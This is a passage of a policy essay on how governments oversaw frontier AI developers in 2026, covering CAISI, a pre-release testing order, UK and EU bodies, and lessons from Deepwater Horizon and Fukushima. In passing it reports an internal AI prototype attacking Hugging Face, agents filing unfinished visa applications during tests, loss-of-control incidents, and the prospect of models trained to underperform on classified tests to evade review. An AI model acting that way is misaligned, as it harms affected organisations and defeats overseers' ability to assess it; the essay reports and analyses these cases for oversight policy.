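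No statute sets out these duties, so a commerce secretary can change them at will, and developers submit models only because they have agreed to. By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had all signed testing agreements. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a body that relies on such agreements is not independent of the industry, however rigorous its tests. She has a point, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid annoying it.

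In 2026, however, most of the pressure on CAISI came from the White House. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* notes that he had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. Putting a developer's former employee in charge of testing its models raises a conflict of interest, but his background was known when he was hired, and selling the shares is the usual remedy.

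His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

The White House also restricted what CAISI could publish. In May, White House officials had it take down an announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The main work under that order finished in August, but in November, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found that the centre was still not publishing.

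Keeping some results secret makes sense, because a report explaining how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers. But halting publication entirely also hides whether officials take the findings into account. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the June stop order. It also reports that Fall was briefed on the model's capabilities, but that this work had little influence on the decision. Nobody outside the government knows what the tests found. The public learned of CAISI's later test of the repaired safeguards only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

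CAISI's small budget is a further weakness. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

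### Reporting to the White House

In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who asked not to be named. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

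Critics fear that the President's staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the administration or the companies it favours. An informal arrangement makes this easier because it leaves no clear record of who told an evaluator to make which changes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and neglecting risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

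The opposing argument is that independence does little good if decision-makers ignore the body's advice. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. The June order supports this argument. According to Transformer, its outcome depended on a struggle among people with access to the President, who included his chief of staff and the treasury secretary but not CAISI's director. A centre with allies in the White House might also get funding more easily.

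But CAISI has already had some of this closeness, and it did not help much. A senior Commerce official told The Information that in about April Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre with him. In the following months CAISI lost a director, stopped publishing and had little influence on the biggest decision in its field. Being part of the Commerce Department did not protect it from the White House either. Britain has combined closeness with a public role. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute still publishes its work.

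Moving CAISI's leaders closer to the President is reasonable only if they can put their findings on record and keep their jobs when the findings are unwelcome. Neither protection exists now. Some members of Congress want to write CAISI's role into law, which would at least make it harder to abolish or ignore.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, led officials to silence CAISI. An earlier draft had asked developers to give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before release. Trump cancelled the signing of that draft because he worried about slowing innovation, then signed a version that cut the period to 30 days.

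The order mostly concerns hacking. Its text, published in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process for new models:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this with a classified test of the model's "advanced cyber capabilities", after consulting other officials.
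2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order gives CAISI no named role. The Commerce Department takes part through the director of NIST, whom the agencies in charge must consult. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

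A cyber test will not detect every dangerous model, and the process might never cover one that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. The 30 days also depend on a planned release, so the process is a poor fit for an internal prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers might decline to take part or the review might be too short to find the risks.

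The 30-day limit also protects developers less than it appears to. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, points out that the government has no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for giving its views on the trusted partners. A developer that waits for both could wait much longer than a month.

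### What happened to the August deadline

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the tests and the voluntary framework, and they appear to have met the deadline. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but would not say what was in it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The administration did not publish the framework, although it is unclassified. The tests and the threshold for a covered model are classified.

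The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for the records and received 132 pages. Marcus found nearly everything of interest blacked out (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

Classifying the test questions makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do badly on them to escape review. Keeping the procedure secret is much harder to justify, because publishing how long a review takes, who signs the result and how a company can object would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser quoted by thezvi, adds that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether the model they are training is covered.

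### How the government reviews releases now

In practice, a developer that expects its model to be covered talks to the government before release and gives it access to the model. OpenAI did this with Astra, and Altman called the process "productive". CAISI takes part in the testing, though officials have not said publicly how it and the NSA divide the work. If officials are worried, they can ask for changes, a delay or a limited release, as they did with GPT-5.6. The developer then makes the formal decision to release the model. Neither side has to publish the result or disclose that a review took place.

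thezvi calls this a licensing system in all but name. That goes too far as a description of the law, since a company can decline and release its model anyway, although after the June stop order it would be taking a large risk. Because nobody has to disclose a refusal, outsiders can't tell whether any developer has taken it.

Access does not guarantee a good test, either. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. An agent can book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, so an evaluator has to examine every step. That is hard to do in 30 days when a model takes thousands of steps over several days.

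### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum calling it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic, one of the six companies the Force monitors, is suing the Pentagon. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

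Describing the Force's role in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton said that Americans want to know the government is "requiring frontier labs" to address harms. He also said that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected when its agents submitted unfinished visa applications to the State Department during tests.

Yet no statute gives the Force power over companies. It can ask, recommend and publicise, and its members can use the powers of their own agencies. Ferguson's commission, for instance, can act against companies that deceive customers, which might include one that falsely claimed to have hired a safety auditor.

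The Force's main task is a report to the President, due 120 days after the Force was set up, or about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force's reported charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get past safeguards. Such a duty would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but whether to impose it is still an open question. Representative Lori Trahan has objected that the Force has no strategy backed by Congress.

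The Force has made one practical advance, which is to attach dates to the Accord that the companies signed in September. It met SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
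- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These promises are still voluntary, and they set no date for the auditors to finish. By January 1, all six companies could have hired an auditor without any of the auditors having examined a model. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. But the dates are useful, because it will be obvious if a company has no auditor by January.

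Private auditors also make CAISI's role less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if the companies set up their own. At least in an emergency, the government needs an evaluator that works for it and can compare models from rival companies. An auditor under contract to one of those companies may not be able to do that.

### What the British institute can compel

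The AI Security Institute, a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no power to compel developers. It cannot demand a model's weights, or make a company repair a fault or delay a release. It can test any public model on its own initiative, as any customer can, but it needs the developer's agreement to get early access or a version with fewer safeguards.

The British institute's influence comes from being useful. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is imperfect, because companies choose what goes into these documents and some of CAISI's findings may be secret. Still, a developer that publishes a foreign government's criticisms of its product presumably thinks the testing is competent.

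The institute is also well connected. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British companies on defending their systems, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. If the institute found a serious danger, ministers would probably hear about it the same day.

British ministers might use emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, but the institute has no formal role in that decision, and a British order would be hard to enforce against a model on American servers. The institute's arrangement with developers has worked because they have wanted its help. The institute has never had to deal with a developer that refused access to a model British officials feared.

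### How an EU alert works

The EU's scientific panel has a legal right to issue alerts. The Commission selects up to 60 members for their expertise. The AI Act requires them to be independent of AI developers and forbids them from taking instructions from anyone in their work for the panel. Staff at CAISI and the British institute have no comparable protection.

Article 90 of the Act lets the panel send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model meets these conditions if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation.

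The alert must identify a contact at the developer and describe the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel needs only "reason to suspect", a low threshold that does not require proof. The panel can make a reasoned request for the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but it cannot demand them itself.

After receiving an alert, the Commission may demand information or evaluate the model. Before doing either, it must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states. It must also tell the Board what measures it takes. But the Act does not oblige the Commission to open an investigation, even if the alert is well argued, and sets no deadline for deciding whether to.

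A panel of specialists should not be able to take a product away from millions of people by a vote, so there is good reason to let the Commission decide whether to act on the panel's warnings. However, the Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates over trade with the United States, so it may have reasons for inaction that have little to do with safety. If the Commission had to answer the panel in writing within a few days, it would still make the decision, but it would find it harder to ignore a warning quietly.

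### The first 24 hours

Suppose the Friday evening report about the power grid reaches Brussels, London and Washington at the same time.

In Brussels, the AI Office could call the developer at once, ask what it knew and suggest a temporary restriction. It could also formally demand information, but probably wouldn't have a full answer by Saturday. An alert from the panel would probably take longer, since its members have other jobs and would have to agree on the reasons, and the alert would only start an assessment. The Office might not have an official report from the developer yet. A flaw that nobody has exploited may not count as an incident. For serious incidents, the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice that most leading developers have signed allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

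In London, the institute could start testing that night. If it had examined the model before release, it would already have the tools and some idea of the model's weaknesses. Its staff could try the reported technique, give the same task to other models and pass the results to the National Cyber Security Centre, which could warn grid operators. Leung could brief the prime minister. Britain would have to persuade the developer or the US government to restrict the model itself.

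CAISI could run the same comparison under its testing agreements. Its staff are well qualified to do it and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. They could have a rough result by Saturday morning and send it to Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross. But they could not order a restriction, and under the present instructions they could not publish what they found. Lutnick could send the developer another export-control letter within hours, without waiting for the result.

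## Whether government direction weakens technical safety judgement

A commerce secretary who can send an export-control letter before anyone has tested the model can overrule its engineers within hours. Critics of this power worry about bad orders, but it could also make the engineers' own safety judgement worse, even in years when nobody uses it. That argument has four premises:

- Developers know their systems better than anyone else does.
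- Officials weigh matters other than safety, such as elections, trade and the government's reputation.
- People who expect someone to overrule them take less responsibility for their decisions.
- Developers who suffer for reporting a danger will report fewer dangers.

If all four claims hold, a government that directs developers gets worse decisions now, and less careful engineers and less information later. A single stop order to a frontier developer provides little evidence either way. The 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident provide more. In both, a government stepped in while a company was struggling to control its own technology, and investigators later worked out in detail who had decided what.

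### Do developers know best?

A developer has a model's training history, its test results and records of how customers use it, while officials usually have only what somebody chooses to show them. This is a good reason to listen to the developer but a weaker reason to defer to it, because even the people who know a system best may not know enough about a failure that nobody has seen before.

BP was in that position after 20 April 2010, when its Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, gives the fullest account of how the company and the government stopped the flow. It relies partly on confidential interviews.

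At first the government left the engineering to BP. Its regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had at most four or five people in Houston, where BP ran the operation. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half the meetings he was supposed to attend. The regulator's staff checked BP's procedures for hazards but did not ask whether a plan was likely to work. When senior officials asked two of them what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company.

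BP's greater knowledge did not make its forecasts reliable. In early May it lowered a 98-ton steel dome towards the larger of two leaks, to funnel the oil up to a ship. It told the leaders of the Interior Department that the chance of success was "Medium/High", though one of its senior executives later said its engineers had put the chance at 50% at best. Gas and seawater formed a slushy ice that blocked the dome and made it float. At the end of May BP tried a "top kill", pumping heavy drilling mud into the well to force the oil back down. Its chief executive publicly put the chance of success at 60 to 70%, while a contractor who worked on the attempt privately thought it was "tiny". BP tried on three successive days and failed each time.

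Whether either plan would work depended on how much oil was coming out, which nobody knew. BP's head of engineering recalled that the top kill was unlikely to work if the flow exceeded 15,000 barrels a day. The government later estimated that the flow in early May had been about 60,000. American law sets penalties for oil spills partly by the barrel, so BP had little financial reason to measure the flow carefully. But the government's official figure at the time was only 5,000, which was less accurate than the 13,000 to 14,000 that people at BP considered the maximum. An official who overruled BP based on that figure would have been relying on a worse estimate than the company's.

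### How federal scientists came to direct BP

On 10 May President Obama told his energy secretary, Steven Chu, to assemble a scientific team. Chu had won a Nobel Prize in physics, and his advisers included Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Only some of the team had worked with oil and gas, so they spent much of May learning the subject. They had no formal place in the chain of command. Scientists from three national laboratories worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's headquarters while the regulator and the Coast Guard worked on the third, and one of the regulator's staff never met the scientists. BP answered questions but did not volunteer data, so the scientists had to know what to ask for.

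The government supervised BP more closely after the top kill failed. On the night of 28 May, Lars Herbst, a regional director of the regulator, and Kevin Cook, a Coast Guard admiral, walked into a closed BP meeting and said they had a right to be there. In June the Coast Guard required BP to submit its plans for review before acting on them. From 8 July Admiral Thad Allen, who led the national response, had to approve each major step himself.

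The scientists made BP plan for the worst case, which one adviser said the company had not done consistently. They concluded that about 100,000 barrels leaking into the surrounding rock would be enough to reach the sea floor, and BP dropped a more optimistic figure. They pushed BP to use pressure sensors accurate to within 2 pounds per square inch, because the existing sensor was accurate only to within 400. Garwin suggested collecting oil through side pipes on the valves above the well, and by mid-June BP was doing so. In July Chu and Allen delayed a critical test by a day because Exxon and Shell had raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered.

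Some of the advisers' ideas wasted time. They directed BP to put a pressure gauge in a loose-fitting cap that was collecting oil, though several laboratory scientists doubted that the readings would be useful. An underwater vehicle had to stay attached to the gauge while teams from three national laboratories tried to interpret the readings, but the gauge was probably clogged with ice and stuck in one position. BP's head of engineering complained that theoretical scientists think about risk differently from engineers and had slowed the work. The government's scientists had limited sympathy for this complaint because BP's well had just blown out.

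The government's scientists were probably too willing to accept BP's explanation of why the top kill had failed. BP thought the mud had escaped through weak points in one of the well's steel linings. If so, sealing the well might force oil out sideways into the rock and up through the sea floor, where containing it would be almost impossible. The scientists were sceptical but thought the theory plausible enough to worry about, and they and BP set aside sealing the well. Several of the scientists later concluded that the flow had simply been too strong for the mud.

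### The decision to keep the well shut

By July BP had a "capping stack", a tight-fitting set of valves that could close the well completely. Closing it would also test the well, because pressure would build up in a sound well and stay low in a leaking one. The danger was a leak through the sea floor. Petroleum News' *The science behind Macondo well capping* notes that this would have been much harder to deal with than the existing leak. Before the test, BP and the government agreed on what to do at each pressure.

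| Pressure after closing the well | Likely meaning | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6,000 psi | Major damage to the well | Reopen it within 6 hours |
| 6,000 to 7,500 psi | A medium-sized leak, or a reservoir that had lost much of its oil | Test for 24 hours |
| Above 7,500 psi | Little risk of a leak | Test for the full 48 hours |

BP closed the well at 2:25 p.m. on 15 July. The pressure reached just over 6,600 psi and rose slowly, which put it in the uncertain range. One government scientist calculated from this that the well was leaking about 3,500 barrels a day. Garwin wanted BP to stop immediately and wondered whether it was already too late. After an hour and a half, the advisers agreed that the Coast Guard should order BP to reopen the well, and nobody at the meeting appears to have argued for keeping it closed.

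BP disagreed, and Herbst, who had not been at the meeting, looked at the data and sided with the company. Cook then reminded the senior officials that they had already agreed to give the test 24 hours at this pressure. They kept the well shut overnight. Meanwhile Paul Hsieh, a government scientist in California, used a colleague's phone photograph of the pressure readings to build a model of a depleted reservoir that explained the low pressure without any significant leak. The next morning he and BP each argued for keeping the well shut. It stayed shut, and the government reviewed the decision every six hours.

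Under the agreed limits, waiting a night added fairly little risk even if the advisers were right. The government had decided to tolerate a leak of 20,000 barrels, a fifth of what it thought would reach the sea floor. At 3,500 barrels a day, a leak would have taken nearly six days to reach that limit. The advisers also feared that the instruments might miss a leak, which was a better reason to hurry, but the limit left some margin for that too.

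BP was right about the most important decision of the summer, and officials would also have been right if they had deferred to the company. But BP was right partly because of what the government had added, including accurate sensors, a rule agreed in advance and a second model by someone outside BP. In May, when officials mostly did defer, nobody in government tested the company's optimism about the dome.

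AI developers can be equally ignorant of what their systems are doing. OpenAI knew more than anyone about its models in July 2026 and still took a week to realise that they were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders can learn enough to help, but Chu's team needed weeks and the officials in the Friday evening case have hours. Before the emergency began, the officials would need experts, access to the model and something like the three pressure ranges. For example, a developer and CAISI could agree in advance to restrict a model at once if a reported jailbreak produced attacks that no other public model could carry out, and to restrict it for 24 hours if the first tests were unclear.

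### Officials weigh matters other than safety

Officials answer to voters and superiors and must consider trade and foreign policy, so they may stop a safe model or demand a dangerous one for reasons that have little to do with engineering. The June 2026 order, for instance, gave the NSA controls on foreign access that it had wanted before anyone reported a jailbreak. But weighing such matters is part of an official's job, and Feaver's "right to be wrong" applies to how much risk a society should accept. Developers are also influenced by concerns other than engineering, mostly money, and voters cannot remove developers as they can officials.

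At Fukushima, people suspected both the prime minister and the plant's owner of putting other concerns ahead of safety. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity that cooled the reactors. By the next afternoon workers were running out of fresh water to pump into reactor 1 and turned to seawater. Seawater can ruin a reactor permanently, and critics accused the owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), of hesitating in order to save its investment. TEPCO's *The Decision to Inject Seawater Which Would Lead to the Decommissioning* (2011) responds that cooling was urgent and that seawater was the only option once the fresh water was gone.

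The sequence of events supports the company on this point, though the company compiled the record itself. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* (2011), the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, ordered preparations to inject seawater at about noon on 12 March, while fresh water was still going in, and the company's president approved. An explosion at 3:36 p.m. damaged the hoses. Seawater injection began at 7:04 p.m., an hour after the industry minister formally ordered it.

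Prime Minister Naoto Kan was also thinking about safety when he asked whether seawater could restart the nuclear chain reaction. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), which compares the four Japanese inquiries into the accident, reports the cabinet inquiry's finding that neither of the two senior nuclear regulators advising him gave a proper answer. Kan did not know that his minister had already ordered the seawater pumping. His question was reasonable, and the problem was poor technical advice rather than a politician putting votes ahead of safety.

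The National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) documents how commercial interests affected TEPCO's safety decisions in the years before the Fukushima accident. From 2006 TEPCO knew that a large tsunami could cut off all power at the plant. It fought new safety rules because they might interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, and it decided on its own to move the deadline for an earthquake safety review from 2009 to 2016. The regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, let the delays continue.

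Some of TEPCO's own engineers had seen the danger. *Lessons From Fukushima* cites a private inquiry's finding that in 2006 a TEPCO engineering department presented a simulation of a larger tsunami than the company had assumed, and that senior managers dismissed it as "academic". A regulator that insisted on better defences would have been siding with these engineers in overruling their managers.

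AI developers have similar conflicts, because releasing a new model brings in revenue and delaying it lets a rival get ahead. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it first described the flaw in Fable 5 as minor. That description may have been sincere, but investors and officials had reason to want a second opinion. Outside authorities can also strengthen the position of safety staff, as two state attorneys general did at OpenAI when they barred directors from considering stockholders' interests in safety decisions.

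### People who expect to be overruled take less responsibility

Engineers whose superiors might reverse any decision may stop making decisions, or start guessing what their superiors want. TEPCO's head office did something like this on 12 March. At about 7:25 p.m., 21 minutes after the pumping began, its liaison at the prime minister's office reported that the office had not yet approved it. On TEPCO's account, this was not an order to stop. Head office nevertheless assumed it could not continue without Kan's approval and, after consulting the plant, decided to suspend pumping. The liaison expected only a short pause. Yoshida thought nothing mattered more than getting water into the reactor, and he kept pumping.

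The public heard a different story at first. On 22 May, The Japan Times' *Sources Kan halted cooling day after quake* (2011) cited government sources who said Kan had ordered a 55-minute halt to seawater injection. Five days later, The Japan Times' *Tepco now says reactor seawater injection wasn't halted* (2011) reported that Tepco had reversed its earlier announcement and now said the injection had not stopped, and that Kan denied giving any such order.

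The parliamentary inquiry severely criticised political interference. It found that Kan's office should have left matters such as seawater to TEPCO, and that it disrupted the chain of command by contacting the plant directly. Shuya Nomura, a member of the inquiry, told reporters that Kan's aides had rung the plant with questions that were often "inappropriate and very basic", according to the Taipei Times (2012). The inquiry thought this involvement allowed TEPCO to abdicate its responsibility, so that head office ended up merely relaying the prime minister's wishes. It also thought Kan's office had neglected its proper job of protecting the public while it concentrated on the reactors.

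The journalist Yoichi Funabashi organised the private inquiry, often known as the independent commission, through a new think tank. It took a somewhat more favourable view of Kan, although it agreed that almost all his office's interventions either had no effect or caused needless confusion and stress. It gave him some credit for 15 March, when he believed TEPCO wanted to withdraw all its workers from the plant, refused to allow it, and set up a joint headquarters inside the company's offices. The cabinet inquiry also thought the headquarters helped, because the government had been struggling to get information from TEPCO. The parliamentary inquiry called the decision to set it up "unfathomable" and doubted that TEPCO had ever planned a complete withdrawal.

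Much of this disagreement depends on what TEPCO's president meant in some unclear conversations. If he was asking to abandon the plant, Kan's refusal may have prevented a much larger disaster; if he was not, a direct question would have worked as well. In either case, forbidding a company to abandon a dangerous system is very different from supervising its pumps, because it keeps the company responsible and requires little engineering knowledge from a prime minister.

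The interference probably did little harm to reactor 1. All four inquiries found that Yoshida kept the water flowing, and according to TEPCO's own analysis, core damage began at about 6:50 p.m. on 11 March, a full day before the argument over seawater. The inquiries disagree less about Kan's visit to the plant on the morning of 12 March than their wording suggests. The parliamentary inquiry's summary criticises the visit for taking up the operators' time, but *Lessons From Fukushima* reports that the same inquiry found it had not hindered the emergency response.

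Responsibility was also unclear inside TEPCO before any politician became involved. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* reports that soon after 5 p.m. on 11 March, Yoshida told his staff to consider using fire engines to pump in water. The emergency procedures did not cover this method, so no team saw it as its job, and nobody made specific preparations until early the next morning. By 2:45 a.m. the reactor had gone more than 11 hours without water.

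Yoshida was right to keep pumping seawater, but his case is weak support for the view that engineers should resist political orders. He defied his own head office while carrying out the only formal government order in force, which told TEPCO to pump. His silence also left the public misinformed, because TEPCO was still saying in May that the pumping had stopped. If the chain reaction had restarted that night, officials would have been looking for the cause with false information. An engineer who left an AI model running while telling officials it was off would create the same danger and would lack Yoshida's justification.

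At Macondo, close supervision did not make BP's engineers passive. A senior BP executive told the National Commission's staff that installing the capping stack, which took place under the strictest oversight, was the best operation of the whole effort. BP practised the entire procedure on land and worked out in advance which tool each bolt needed. Its engineers also had 11 weeks of experience by then, so supervision may not explain the success. But officials in Houston made BP propose and defend each step, which left the company responsible for its plan, whereas TEPCO's managers in Tokyo were trying to obey an order that nobody had given.

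Governments that try to improve their emergency arrangements after a disaster do not always succeed. A follow-up inquiry, the International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), complained that the prime minister's office still lacked an effective command structure when Covid-19 arrived.

### When candour costs more than concealment

The June order strengthened an old worry about disclosure. Maldonado warns in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that companies may become less transparent about vulnerabilities if the government responds to transparency with recalls.

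As an example with invented figures, suppose a developer finds a serious flaw in its own model. If it reports the flaw, there is a 50% chance that the government will shut the model down, which would cost the developer $1 billion. If it hides the flaw, there is a 20% chance that someone will find out and the government will impose a $2 billion penalty. The expected cost is $500 million for reporting and $400 million for hiding, so a developer that counted only money would hide the flaw.

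More generally, let *s* be the chance that a report leads to a shutdown, *L* the cost of the shutdown, *d* the chance of detection and *P* the penalty for concealment. Reporting is cheaper when *sL* is less than *dP*. With the other values here unchanged, reporting becomes cheaper if the chance of shutdown falls below 40%, the chance of detection rises above 25% or the penalty rises above $2.5 billion. The table shows a few ways to reverse the choice.

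| Change to the example | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | $400 million | Hide |
| Graduated response: a 50% chance of a $100 million restriction and a 10% chance of a shutdown | $150 million | $400 million | Report |
| Better detection: the chance of discovery rises to 40% | $500 million | $800 million | Report |
| Shorter shutdowns: each costs $700 million | $350 million | $400 million | Report |

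The original example understates the expected cost of hiding a flaw, because a government that discovered one would probably consider a shutdown as well as a penalty. If it had the same 50% chance of ordering a shutdown, discovery would cost the developer an average of $2.5 billion. Hiding the flaw would then have an expected cost of $500 million, the same as reporting it.

Better detection and larger penalties discourage a developer from hiding what it has found, but the developer can still protect itself by finding less. A safety team that expects every serious discovery to endanger the company's main product may struggle to get money for more tests. A graduated response avoids this weakness because discovering a flaw does less harm to the developer. Outside testing also helps, because it makes ignorance of a flaw a weaker defence.

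Maldonado's version of a graduated response would give the developer confidential notice of a jailbreak and a fixed period to repair it. If the repair failed, officials could restrict the dangerous behaviour or limit access to certain customers. They would go straight to a full shutdown only when there was a credible risk of catastrophe. This is sensible for most flaws, but the exception for catastrophic risk will cause arguments because officials who want a shutdown will usually believe there is such a risk.

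The June order is an imperfect example of a developer being punished for candour, because Amazon, not Anthropic, told the government about the flaw. Amazon may be more hesitant to report another, having helped to shut down the best product of a company in which it was a major investor. Anthropic, however, promised after the episode to report significant jailbreaks quickly. This suggests that pressure can increase disclosure, at least temporarily and in stated commitments.

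Companies also hide bad news when they face no threat of a shutdown. For two months after the Fukushima accident, TEPCO said that three reactors had suffered "core damage", although it knew the damage was much worse. According to an Associated Press report in the South China Morning Post, lawyers working for the company later found that its president had told his deputy to avoid the word "meltdown". The reactors were already wrecked, so TEPCO was not hiding the damage to keep them running. Companies also find it hard to discuss a danger after promising the public that there is none. Funabashi and Kitazawa blame a public myth of "absolute safety" for part of the industry's failure to prepare.

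People in the AI industry may be similarly silent. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. The letter is not strong evidence by itself, because the groups want binding rules and gave no details. But OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack fits the complaint, since the leaders who ran its response had not understood how serious the early signs in May were. A stop order would not have punished staff for explaining those signs to their own managers.

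### How sound is the judgement?

Weakening developers' safety judgement matters less if that judgement is poor. Their record since 2025 is mixed. Much of the public evidence comes from people who left, and contented employees rarely publish letters about their employer's safety judgement. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced his departure in January 2025 and said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Neither man identified a particular model that his employer should have withheld.

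Whistleblowers could supply the missing detail. The letter to the Senate mentions "multiple whistleblower accounts" but identifies none. One of its signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the Hugging Face attack. This report is more useful because it concerns a danger that then materialised. It suggests that at least some OpenAI staff had good judgement and that executives did not act on it.

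Safety staff sometimes prevail, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or accepted its safety committee's requests for delay. These cases are reassuring, but the accounts of them come from the company and its committee, and the public cannot see the decisions in which a safety team objected and was overruled.

In autumn 2026, Amodei called for slower development of new models while Anthropic went on building them, which may be the most revealing evidence. One explanation is that he thought the pace unsafe but did not think one company could change it by stopping, which is also the reasoning in Anthropic's safety policy. A cynic could say instead that a leading company benefits if everyone slows down, but the first explanation is simpler. If it is right, competition has already weakened the link between what a developer's experts believe and what the developer does, and a government order that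 applied to all the leading companies could partly restore that link.

A safety engineer who wants another week of tests may welcome an official who insists on seeing the results, but has reason to fear one who wants the model by Monday for use in a war. Officials can support safety staff against their managers or join the managers in ignoring them, so it is misleading to treat "the developer's judgement" as a single thing that officials either respect or damage.

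### Which forms of direction do damage

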